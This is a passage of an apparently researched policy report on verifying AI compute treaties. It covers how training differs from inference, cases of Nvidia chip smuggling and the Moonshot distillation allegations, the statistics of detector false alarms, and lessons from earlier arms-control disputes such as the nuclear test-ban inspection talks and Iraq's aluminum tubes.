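Even a perfect record of what the chips did may not show whether an operator was training a model. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. A model learning mathematics might write 16 solutions to each problem for a program to check. Writing the solutions is inference, since the parameters do not change until afterwards.

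The inference can make up most of the computation. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and the developer uses one in four solutions for training. Each token then takes about 200 billion operations to write and, on average, another 150 billion for training. If the run takes 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in total, only 0.6 × 10^26 are for training in the narrow sense. Under a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the run would be illegal only if the agreement counted the inference.

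Inference would take up an even larger share of the time, because chips usually write text less efficiently than they train. If they reached 10 percent of their maximum speed when writing and 40 percent when training, they would spend about 84 percent of their time writing, and a meter would record mostly inference with short stretches of training. None of the three experiments lists reinforcement learning among its workloads, so it is unclear how often their detectors would flag it. A developer could also generate the solutions in one data center and update the model in another. The first center's operator could then truthfully say that the center runs only inference, even though that inference is part of a training run.

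Developers also use models to write training data for other models. This is inference too, and it becomes part of training only if someone later trains on the text. A company might have a model summarize documents for customers in March and decide in June to train a new model on the summaries, a purpose no sensor could have recorded in March. An agreement that counted all such work toward its limits would cover many ordinary services, but if it counted none, a state could do much of the preparation for a banned model outside those limits.

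Fine-tuning poses the opposite problem. It trains an existing model further, often on specialized data, so it is physically training, but it is usually far too small to matter. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on one billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of a threshold of 10^26. Gargiulo and Kulp used fine-tuning for their training recordings, so their detector would correctly flag it as training. An accuser could then announce that inspectors had found training at a site declared for inference. This would be true, but if the agreement set a threshold, the run would not be a violation unless the operator also had to declare smaller runs.

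The rhythm does not reliably show how large a job is either. In Ko and Zhu's model, fine-tuning has a rhythm of 0.3 to 0.7 cycles a second and other training 0.5 to 1.5, so the ranges overlap. Total power use would not resolve this, because it limits the amount of computation only weakly, as Kimpson and colleagues found in their study of covert computation. A cloud company that says its customers ran thousands of small fine-tuning jobs would therefore need records of those jobs to show that they were not one large run.

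## Allegations of chip smuggling through Southeast Asia

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, and American officials have often accused Chinese companies of obtaining them anyway. Many of these accusations concern diversion, which means sending controlled chips to a buyer or country that the export license did not cover. Officials typically allege that a company in Southeast Asia orders servers as if for its own use, then sends them to China. But a company that really is building a data center in Malaysia or Thailand would place the same order. A few of the accusations have reached court, and the outcomes of some are known.

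### Nvidia's sales to Singapore

Nvidia's revenue was $130 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. According to Voronoi (2025), customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion of this, or 18.1 percent, compared with $17.1 billion for China. Singapore is a small city-state with little spare land or power for data centers. Anyone who assumed that the chips were shipped to the billing addresses would conclude that Singapore was buying far more than it could use and passing the rest on.

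Nvidia said that its customers use Singapore mainly for centralized invoicing, and that shipments there made up less than 2 percent of revenue. Two percent of $130 billion is $2.6 billion, so goods worth at least $21 billion were billed to Singapore and delivered somewhere else. This would be expected if large companies run their Asian purchasing from offices in Singapore. But a smuggler could also pay from Singapore and have servers delivered to another country, and the sale would look the same in Nvidia's accounts.

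The shipping figure is better evidence than the billing figure, but it doesn't rule out smuggling either. It comes from Nvidia, which has an interest in the answer, and it presumably doesn't track a shipment beyond where it first arrived.

Nvidia's accounts for the following year instead assign revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters, according to EdgarTools' *Segment Information*, a copy of part of the filing. Nvidia warns there that the end customer and the shipping location may be elsewhere. This basis is no better for tracing chips, because a sale to a server manufacturer headquartered in California counts as American even if the finished servers go to Asia.

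Direct estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that between about ten thousand and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. By comparison, Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's chip sales are mostly accurate to within a factor of 1.5. The think tank's estimate supports the claim that smuggling was a real problem, but it doesn't show whether a particular company took part.

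### DeepSeek and the servers sent to Malaysia

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at low cost. American officials started looking into whether it had obtained restricted chips through intermediaries, including some in Singapore. DeepSeek had reported training on the H800, a slower version of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until late 2023, and it supported DeepSeek's account. The model's quality was weak evidence of smuggling, since DeepSeek's engineers might have used their permitted chips more efficiently.

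The suspicion returned a year later in a more specific form. According to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters report, a senior Trump administration official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip. Because this claim concerns a newer model, even if true it does not show that the officials of early 2025 were right about the older one.

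In February 2025, Singapore's prosecutors brought fraud charges over servers that suppliers had sold to companies in Singapore and that were then sent to Malaysia. *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) reported in July 2026 that one of the accused, Alan Wei Zhaolun of the Aperia Group, had pleaded not guilty. The prosecutors allege that he and three others misrepresented themselves to obtain servers containing Nvidia chips, then rerouted the servers to China. They also accuse him of money laundering.

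The main charge is fraud, so the court will probably focus on what the accused told the suppliers. It could convict them of lying about who would use the servers even if nobody established where every server ended up. It could also acquit them because prosecutors failed to prove the lie, even if the chips had reached China. Either verdict might leave unclear who had the chips, which is what the parties to an AI treaty would want to know.

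Malaysia responded to such cases in July 2025 by requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Honest traders now have a document to show, and shipping without a permit is itself an offense, which is easier to prove than a shipment's final destination. But the requirement does not apply to a Chinese company that leaves the chips in Malaysia and uses them over the internet.

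In 2025 American officials investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, was helping Chinese companies get around the export rules. Nvidia said it had looked into the matter and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted the chips. Even if Nvidia was right, Chinese customers could still have been using the chips remotely, which the American rules of the time did not clearly forbid.

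By the end of 2025, it was clear that some smuggling had taken place. In December, American prosecutors announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia chips.

### The Super Micro case

The largest case so far became public in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro Computer, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang from its Taiwan office, and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The prosecutors describe the scheme as follows:

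1. Liaw and Chang had executives of a company in Southeast Asia order servers from Super Micro, supposedly for that company's own use.
2. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States. They traveled through its facilities in Taiwan to the buyer.
3. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
4. The defendants and the buyer's executives produced false records that named the buyer as the final user.

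To get past checks, the group allegedly set up thousands of non-working "dummy" servers where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real ones. Super Micro's auditors came in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. An inspector who only counted the servers and compared serial numbers with the paperwork could have found nothing wrong.

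The Justice Department's figure of $2.5 billion covers everything the Southeast Asian company bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The only amount the department specifically says the group diverted is at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. The total may well be much higher, since the prosecutors refer to "massive quantities". News reports often give $2.5 billion as the size of the scheme, but the announcement does not say that servers worth that much were diverted.

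Even the smaller amount, $510 million, would matter under an AI treaty. If servers cost $40,000 per chip, it would buy about 12,750 chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice, together they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 227 days. A few weeks of shipments could therefore supply enough chips for a training run that a treaty might prohibit.

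Supermicro said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct violated company policy and that it was cooperating with the investigation. Prosecutors have not charged the company. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Supermicro added in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Nvidia says it has strict compliance procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Those procedures may be strict, but they would not have prevented this scheme, because the alleged deception happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to a legitimate manufacturer.

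Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Sun at first denied the charges too, according to 高's report from an early hearing, *美超微共同創辦人涉走私輝達AI設備 紐約出庭拒認罪* ("Super Micro co-founder accused of smuggling Nvidia AI equipment denies charges in New York court"). In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty. The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists the four counts he admitted: conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Chang has not appeared in court. The judge had set Liaw's trial for November 2, but *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reported that it had moved to March 2027.

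Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed because he faces prison for what he admitted, although a defendant who makes a deal with prosecutors also has a reason to accept their version of events. The plea does not prove that Liaw directed him or show what China's government knew. The Justice Department's announcement refers only to "customers in China" and does not accuse any government. The evidence in the announcement would not be enough if a treaty required proof that a state had known about the chips, but the state's knowledge would matter little if the treaty held each state responsible for all the chips on its territory.

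This scheme would have been hard to discover from trade statistics. Nvidia's chips went into servers built by Super Micro, which has its headquarters in California, so a table of Nvidia's sales by customer headquarters would presumably count them as American. Super Micro's records named a buyer in Southeast Asia, and customs totals for that country would not show whether the buyer kept the servers. The announcement relies instead on messages between the defendants, false documents and video from a warehouse. The $21 billion gap in the Singapore figures is more than eight times the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought from Super Micro, but it may have come entirely from ordinary invoicing.

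The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes a case against three people who allegedly tried to get millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a Californian company and ship them to China through Thailand. The charges came on March 25, less than a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026). In early October, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, Constantin reports.

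### Moonshot and the chips in Thailand

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot said the model came close to Fable, the leading model of the American company Anthropic. Within a week, on July 22, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using restricted chips and Fable to build Kimi K3.

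According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had also accessed such servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models." He also said the government had "information" that Moonshot had copied Fable. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the copying claim, and that some pointed to technical innovations in K3. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported that Nvidia's boss also disagreed with the White House.

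China's embassy in Washington called the comments "entirely unfounded" and told American officials to stop smearing China's achievements, AsiaOne reports. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that China opposes the "politicisation and weaponisation" of technology and trade. In these replies, Chinese officials denied the charge and questioned the motives behind it, but did not say where Moonshot trained K3 or on which chips. Moonshot could have provided this information, but had not responded as of October.

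The charge about chips contains several claims that would need different evidence. To show that Moonshot acquired GB300 servers, an accuser would need purchase records or the servers themselves. The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese firms. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that a memo in May reaffirmed the ban and that officials had been examining whether companies used a loophole to ship chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

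Access in Thailand is a separate matter, because Moonshot could have rented time on someone else's servers. American lawmakers called such rentals a loophole, and a bill to restrict them was still pending in Congress in the autumn. The Commerce Department did not tighten the rules on overseas data centers until November 2026. Kratsios's claim that Moonshot used the chips in Thailand could therefore be true even if Moonshot broke no export rules in force at the time. Whether it broke any would depend on who owned the servers and the terms on which the owner had bought them.

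The last claim is that Moonshot used the chips for training. Kratsios said only that this was "likely", and Moonshot may have used them to serve customers instead. The operator of the Thai data center would be the best source of evidence, since its contracts and logs could show who rented the chips and perhaps what the renters ran on them. Under a treaty between the United States and China, neither country could send inspectors there unless Thailand agreed.

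When Kratsios made the accusation, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security was still investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were illegally accessing advanced American chips to train their models, according to a report in The Standard that week. The White House may have had intelligence that it could not publish, but outsiders could not check the accusation. The smuggling cases in American courts make it plausible at most. For example, the March charges over chips bound for China through Thailand show that prosecutors suspected that route, but not that Moonshot used it.

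### Distillation and the missing definition

The other half of the charge concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends a large number of prompts to a strong model, called the teacher, and collects its answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. For each answer it calculates

loss = −Σ log(probability the student gave to the teacher's next token),

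where the sum runs over all the tokens in the answer. If the student gave the teacher's next token a probability of 10 percent, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss. At 50 percent, it adds about 0.7. Training lowers this loss, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The developer never needs to see the teacher's parameters.

AI companies routinely use distillation, for instance to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used roughly 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million interactions with its Claude models. Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Moonshot's alleged share was more than 3.4 million exchanges, aimed at skills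 such as coding, reasoning and the use of software tools.

These numbers are more specific than anything Kratsios offered, but they come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. They also predate K3's release by months, so they cannot show that Moonshot distilled Fable for K3. Hamit reports that some experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two releases were so close together.

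If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 3.4 million exchanges would total 6.8 billion tokens. Developers train large models on trillions, so Moonshot could not have built a model like K3 from that text alone. But it could have used the text to improve particular skills, since a few billion tokens of good worked solutions may help more than the same amount of ordinary web text.

Treasury Secretary Bessent offered another kind of evidence on July 21, when he said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. A watermark here is a hidden pattern in the text a model generates, which can leave traces in another model trained on that text. Such traces would suggest that the Chinese model was trained on the American model's text, but they would not show how the developer got it. People post answers from American models all over the internet, so a developer that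 collects web pages will pick some up without opening an account.

Kratsios tried to distinguish legitimate distillation from the "large-scale, covert" kind, but he did not say how many exchanges make it large-scale. The word "covert" is also a problem, because Anthropic restricts access to its models by region. A Chinese developer might have to hide its location to use them at all, and so would count as covert even if it asked only a few hundred questions. These restrictions are an American company's terms of service, which China's government never agreed to enforce. That government says it respects intellectual property and denies the accusations, which leaves open what it would count as improper.

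If a Chinese company bought a collection of Fable's answers from a reseller in a third country, Washington might call it theft through a middleman, while Beijing might see an ordinary purchase of data. The Straits Times' overview of the clashes over AI points out that a compromise would require agreement on which activities are improper and on how to gather evidence and confirm a violation. Much of that evidence would be in the customer records of the company whose model produced the answers, which it would be reluctant to give to a foreign government.

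A training threshold would not settle a charge of distillation, because it does not depend on where the training data came from. A developer could stay well below the threshold and still face the charge, unless the treaty had a separate rule about distillation.

### Which suspicions the evidence supports

The cases differ a great deal in how well accusers have supported them.

| Status | Allegation | Basis |
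|---|---|---|
| Proven | Hao Global and its owner smuggled chips | Guilty pleas |
| Proven | Sun conspired to divert Super Micro servers | Guilty plea |
| Charged | Liaw and Chang took part in the same scheme | Indictment; Liaw denies it |
| Charged | Wei and others deceived server suppliers | Singapore prosecution; Wei denies it |
| Charged | Three people tried to send chips through Thailand | US prosecution |
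| Charged | A California man sent $300 million of servers to China | US prosecution |
| Disputed | Megaspeed helped Chinese companies evade the rules | Official inquiry; Nvidia found no diversion |
| Disputed | DeepSeek trained a later model on banned chips | Statement by a US official |
| Disputed | Moonshot used banned chips and distilled Fable | White House statement; China denies it |
| Unsupported | Sales billed to Singapore show diversion to China | Billing data with an ordinary explanation |
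| Unsupported | DeepSeek's early 2025 model required smuggled chips | Inference from the model's quality |

"Unsupported" here means that the evidence does not establish the allegation, which may still be true. Some of the chips billed to Singapore may well have ended up in China. People who suspected in early 2025 that smugglers were using Southeast Asia were right about that, since the Justice Department says the Super Micro scheme was under way at the time. But they could not have identified the scheme from the Singapore figure, and a government that accused a company based on that figure would have been guessing.

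None of this shows that any of the charges was a pretext. The Chinese foreign ministry came closest to alleging that when it complained of politicization, but this is the accused side's claim about motives, and nobody has published evidence of what Kratsios or the unnamed official who accused DeepSeek believed.

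## Why accusing is cheap and rebutting is expensive

Michael Kratsios could accuse Moonshot without publishing any evidence. To clear itself, Moonshot would have to disclose which chips it used and persuade people that it had used no others. An accusation under an AI treaty would probably also be easier to make than to rebut.

### What each side has to show

State A needs evidence of only one forbidden run to show that state B broke a training threshold, but B has to account for everything its chips did to show that it complied. In the earlier example of a 100-megawatt building with about 70,000 chips, A could base its charge on a single power reading, while B would have to account for 90 days of work, or about 151 million chip-hours. If A does not say which building it suspects, B has to do the same for every large data center it has, and A can still claim that B has another one it has not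 mentioned. A charge that names a building and a month is much easier to answer.

B's answer may also reveal secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, considers what inspectors might request to check a training threshold: chip inventories, network traffic, and details of the training. Inspectors could learn from these how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its training. A rival could also store the data and analyze it years later with better tools, so B cannot know when it answers how much it is giving away.

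A can keep its sources secret, and may have a good reason to, since publishing an intercepted message would show B which channel to close. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that disclosing evidence of cheating may make later cheating harder to detect or weaken other states' incentives to comply. But an accuser with no evidence can give the same reason for its silence, so outsiders can't tell from the secrecy whether the evidence exists or the charge is a pretext.

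### What an accuser can gain

An accuser that does not care whether its charge is true may have several aims:

- It may want an excuse to leave the agreement. A government that finds the limits inconvenient can withdraw and blame its rival's cheating.
- It may want sanctions, such as new restrictions on chip sales, and hope that a charge of cheating will persuade its allies to join in.
- It may want access to its rival's facilities. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspection teams may include spies, who can recruit sources or gather information for a military strike.
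- It may want to force a pause in its rival's work. If the agreement required a suspected site to stop until inspectors had finished, a 30-day stop would cost the building in the example about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the inspectors found nothing.
- It may want support at home. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly said the nation that leads on AI "wins". A government that describes AI as a race can use a rival's alleged cheating to argue for more spending or less regulation.

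A may need to convince only its own voters to win support at home, but it has to convince whoever applies the treaty's rules to get access or a pause. Negotiators can therefore make it harder to obtain an inspection or a pause on weak evidence, but they can do little to stop a minister from using the accusation in a speech.

### What an alarm proves

Suppose a verifier makes one five-minute power recording at each of 10,000 facilities. Its detector performs as well as the one that Kimpson and colleagues tested in simulation, so it flags 96 percent of the facilities that are secretly training and 1 percent of the innocent ones. How much an alarm proves depends on how many facilities are cheating in the first place:

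chance that a flagged facility is cheating = (0.96 × share cheating) ÷ (0.96 × share cheating + 0.01 × share innocent)

| Share of facilities cheating | Violators flagged | Innocent facilities flagged | Chance that a flagged facility is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 960 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 91 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 96 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 49 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 10 of 10 | About 100 of 9,990 | 9 percent |

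The detector is equally good in all three cases, but when violations are rare, false alarms outnumber real detections. An accuser could truthfully say that a detector with a false-alarm rate of only 1 percent had flagged B's site. Most listeners would conclude that B was almost certainly cheating, when the real chance might be 9 percent.

Nobody would know what share of B's facilities cheat. A government that distrusts B might honestly assume one in ten, while a neutral state assumes one in a thousand, and they would draw very different conclusions from the same alarm. As the agreement deters more cheating, a larger share of alarms will be false.

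The false-alarm rate also applies to each five-minute window, and a day has 288 of them. An innocent facility would set off about three alarms a day, or 86 in a month. A could truthfully announce that its monitors had flagged an average innocent site 86 times in a month.

The full count would help B, because a site that trained all day would set off about 276 alarms. The parties could agree to investigate only sites with at least 20 alarms in a day. If false alarms occurred independently, an innocent site would almost never reach that number. A violator could stay below it by training for an hour a day, but would then use only a twenty-fourth of the site's capacity for the forbidden run.

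False alarms often have a lasting cause, such as regular batch jobs, so an innocent site could have more than 20 alarms day after day.

A second, different sign could help more. If one facility in 1,000 cheats, and the second sign is ten times as common at sites that cheat as at sites that don't, it raises the chance that a site is cheating from 9 percent after the first sign to 49 percent. This only works if the two signs have separate innocent causes. A long batch job can explain both a regular power rhythm and an absence of customer traffic, so an accuser who counts them as independent evidence overstates its case.

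### Three inspections or seven

However good the detector, the parties have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this in 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors.

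According to a chronology in TIME, the United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960 and had reduced its demand to seven by February 1963. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960 but withdrew the offer the next year, saying the West wanted to send "NATO spies". By early 1963 it was again willing to consider two or three.

Daley argues that both of these numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical results. The American negotiator Arthur Dean did look for a technical basis. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, he reports telling a Soviet deputy foreign minister that the number of inspections should bear a reasonable scientific relationship to the number of unidentified tremors.

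Suppose there were 70 unidentified tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. With seven inspections, they would have about a 42 percent chance of visiting at least one test site, and with three, about a 20 percent chance. A scientist can calculate both figures, but cannot determine whether a 42 percent chance is enough to deter cheating or whether the difference is worth four more visits by inspectors who might be spies. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that even members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections were necessary.

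Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, looked for a way around the dispute over the number of inspections. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he noted that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas where inspectors would see few secrets. He proposed 15 inspections over five years anywhere in the Soviet Union and another ten around the Kuriles, with no more than four of the first group and three of the second in any one year. The Soviets would get their average of three a year for the country as a whole, and the Americans could still make seven visits in a single year.

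Wiesner did not know whether this would work, because he could not tell why the Soviets refused to go above three. They might not have wanted a ban, Khrushchev might have been bargaining hard, or politics at home might have prevented him from offering more. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

### How doubt raises the standard of proof

Demands for inspections can be as hard to interpret as refusals. *Verification and advanced co-operative security* (Gallagher, 2002) observes that a state may demand intrusive verification because it wants to be confident that others comply, or because it wants the negotiations to fail. *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990) concluded that opponents of arms control made real verification problems worse to block agreements.

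Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) argue in *The politics of verification* that opponents of a test ban in the 1980s misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then presented them as a fatal flaw. In their view, verification was feasible, and the main obstacle was that several American administrations would not face the question of whether to stop developing new weapons that needed testing. Critics of such tactics also complain that the standard changes with the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, cited reporting that many Republican senators judged New START by a different standard from the one they had used for George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty.

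Daley argues that under an AI agreement, the fear of spying and the politics of proof would make each other worse:

1. A state fears that inspectors will learn its secrets, so it restricts their access.
2. With less access, its rival remains unsure whether it complies.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting the higher standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the fear of spying worse.

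The beginning of this loop comes from Coe and Vaynman. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. But the more it reveals, the more the monitoring state could gain by attacking or by building up its own forces, and beyond some point it would prefer to do that than keep the agreement. A deal that relies on inspections is therefore possible only if

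the least transparency that deters cheating ≤ the most transparency the monitored state can safely allow.

Daley also uses work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why some technologies are harder to monitor than others. Missile silos are easy to recognize from a distance. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places AI in between. A large cluster of chips is hard to hide, but the same cluster may serve customers, spies and the army. Inspectors therefore need to see more of what it does, but the state can safely reveal less because so many users share it.

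Better technology does not necessarily solve this. Software that can detect a forbidden run in a stream of data may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. Daley therefore expects the inspected state to plan for the worst case and restrict the data further. Its rival may then treat the restrictions as a sign of guilt, as American officials did with Iraq before the 2003 war.

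Daley's argument is plausible, but he does not measure how strong the effect would be, and his sources disagree about its cause. Coe and Vaynman think that domestic politics makes arms control difficult only because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe. If so, a method that checked computation without revealing secrets would satisfy most critics. Gallagher treats domestic politics as a separate problem, which suggests that determined opponents would still find another objection.

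The talks that led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty support Coe and Vaynman's view. Negotiators gave up on inspections anywhere at any time and found a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving a factory without revealing details of other missiles. They then reached an agreement, though Soviet leaders had also become less worried about inspections. The dispute that Van Der Vink and Paine describe fits Gallagher's view better. Both views are probably right in some cases, and a government can't always tell which kind of case it is facing.

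A more pessimistic view than Daley's is that nobody can verify AI commitments at all, because a state could train a model in a secret data center, spread the work over many sites, or make progress through better algorithms without exceeding any limit on computation. That view is nearly right today for rules on what data centers compute. Harack and colleagues thought it would take about five years of work to make those rules verifiable.

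The pessimists' claim goes too far if it covers every possible commitment. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship. States could probably check a limit on the number of very large data centers in a similar way. The pessimists' case is stronger for limits on small training runs and on what a finished model can do. They also sometimes treat anything short of certain detection as failure, but a state may decide that cheating isn't worth the risk even if it might not get caught.

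This view would also maximize the imbalance between accuser and accused, because no evidence could clear a state of cheating, while leaked documents could still prove its guilt. A government that held this view could accuse a rival over one suspicious sign and reject every rebuttal in advance.

### What accusing can cost

However, a false charge can damage the accuser's credibility. Suppose that one in ten of the states under suspicion is cheating. If A accuses 90 percent of the cheaters and 1 percent of the innocent states, 91 percent of its charges are true. If it also starts making pretextual charges, raising the share of innocent states it accuses to 30 percent, only 25 percent of its charges are true. Other members would then have good reason to ignore A even when it was right.

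But A loses credibility only if people find out that its charges were false. If B cannot clear itself without revealing secrets, the question may stay open for years, and A's reputation may hardly suffer. The difficulty of rebutting a charge therefore also helps to keep the risk of making one low. A state that plans to leave the agreement has less reason to care about its credibility, since it may not need the other members to believe its next charge.

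Honest accusers bear most of the burden of making a charge convincing. A state with real evidence may have to give up an intelligence source to persuade others, a loss that a state with an invented charge does not risk.

A guilty state benefits when people are used to dismissing charges as pretexts. It could call a charge politically motivated without much evidence. ABC News reports that China already accuses the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly in AI. In September 2026, the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development in an essay that also proposed keeping chip restrictions on China. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described his remarks as a "Cold War playbook". A Chinese violator could give the same answer to a true charge, and many people would find it believable. An American violator could say that China was only trying to slow down the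 leader in AI.

A violator can also blame its equipment. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya notes that when a check fails, the result doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. If cheaters can pass off failures as malfunctions, they have less to fear from the checks. But if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, Cankaya expects the agreement to collapse quickly.

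Both dangers weaken the incentive to comply. Cankaya uses a simple rule for deterrence: a state will not cheat if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the cost of getting caught, exceeds what it would gain. False charges complicate this because, as Coe and Vaynman note, a state may then suffer punishment even though it complied. What matters is how much more likely punishment becomes if the state cheats. The state complies if

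gain from cheating < cost of punishment × (chance of punishment if it cheats − chance of punishment if it complies).

The first row of the table below uses the detector's rates for a single test, and the other two use invented numbers.

| Situation | Violator punished | Innocent state punished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members punish whenever the detector raises an alarm | 96 percent | 1 percent | 95 points |
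| Pretextual charges also succeed | 96 percent | 30 percent | 66 points |
| Members then disbelieve half of all charges | 48 percent | 15 percent | 33 points |

Suppose a state would gain half as much from cheating as it would lose from punishment. It complies as long as cheating raises its chance of punishment by more than 50 percentage points. It therefore still complies when pretextual charges succeed, but it starts to cheat when the other members become skeptical of every accusation, because their skepticism spares a larger share of violators than of innocent states.

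A violator could even encourage this skepticism. It could let a harmless site look suspicious, wait for its rival to accuse it publicly, and then invite inspectors in to find nothing. After two or three such embarrassments, the rival might hesitate to report the site where the forbidden training was happening.

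## Earlier disputes over ambiguous evidence

No AI treaty has yet led to a dispute over ambiguous evidence, but governments have often argued over signs of forbidden weapons, and some of those arguments have been resolved. American officials wrongly suspected Iraq of buying tubes to enrich uranium, Russia of testing a nuclear weapon and North Korea of hiding a nuclear plant underground. They were right to doubt Moscow's claim that a Soviet radar was for tracking objects in space.

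### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In 2001 Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The tubes could be used in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, or as bodies for small rockets. That April a junior CIA analyst began arguing that they were for centrifuges, according to *Alluminium tubes*, a copy of a New York Times investigation. By October 2002 most American intelligence agencies had adopted this view. In a joint estimate, they called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program.

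Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and it had a good case. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, by a panel the US president appointed to explain the intelligence failure, notes that in 1996 Iraq had declared to international inspectors rockets with tubes of the same dimensions and material. The Energy Department's nuclear experts also thought rockets more likely. The joint estimate claimed that Iraq had agreed to pay unusually high prices, which suggested a special purpose. But when the Energy Department asked an American manufacturer for a quote on the same tubes, the price was higher than Iraq's, according to Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*.

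Most of the analysts asked whether a centrifuge could use the tubes. It could, but so could a rocket, so they should have asked which program was more likely to order tubes of exactly this kind. Suppose a rocket program would have done so nine times in ten and a centrifuge program one time in ten. An analyst who had thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the chance of centrifuges at

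0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 10 percent.

Someone who started out 90 percent sure of centrifuges should drop to 50 percent. The analysts had some reason to start high, because they had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had hidden a much larger nuclear program than they had thought possible. But many of them didn't lower their estimate. They called the rocket explanation a "cover story" and treated it as one more sign that Iraq was hiding something. The WMD Commission says their theory "almost could not be disproved".

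The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, about two years after the theory first appeared. American investigators could search the country freely only after the invasion. They concluded that Iraq had wanted the tubes for 81-millimeter rockets and found no evidence of a plan to use them in centrifuges. The US government had other arguments for the war, but the tubes were the main evidence for the claim that Iraq was building a nuclear weapon.

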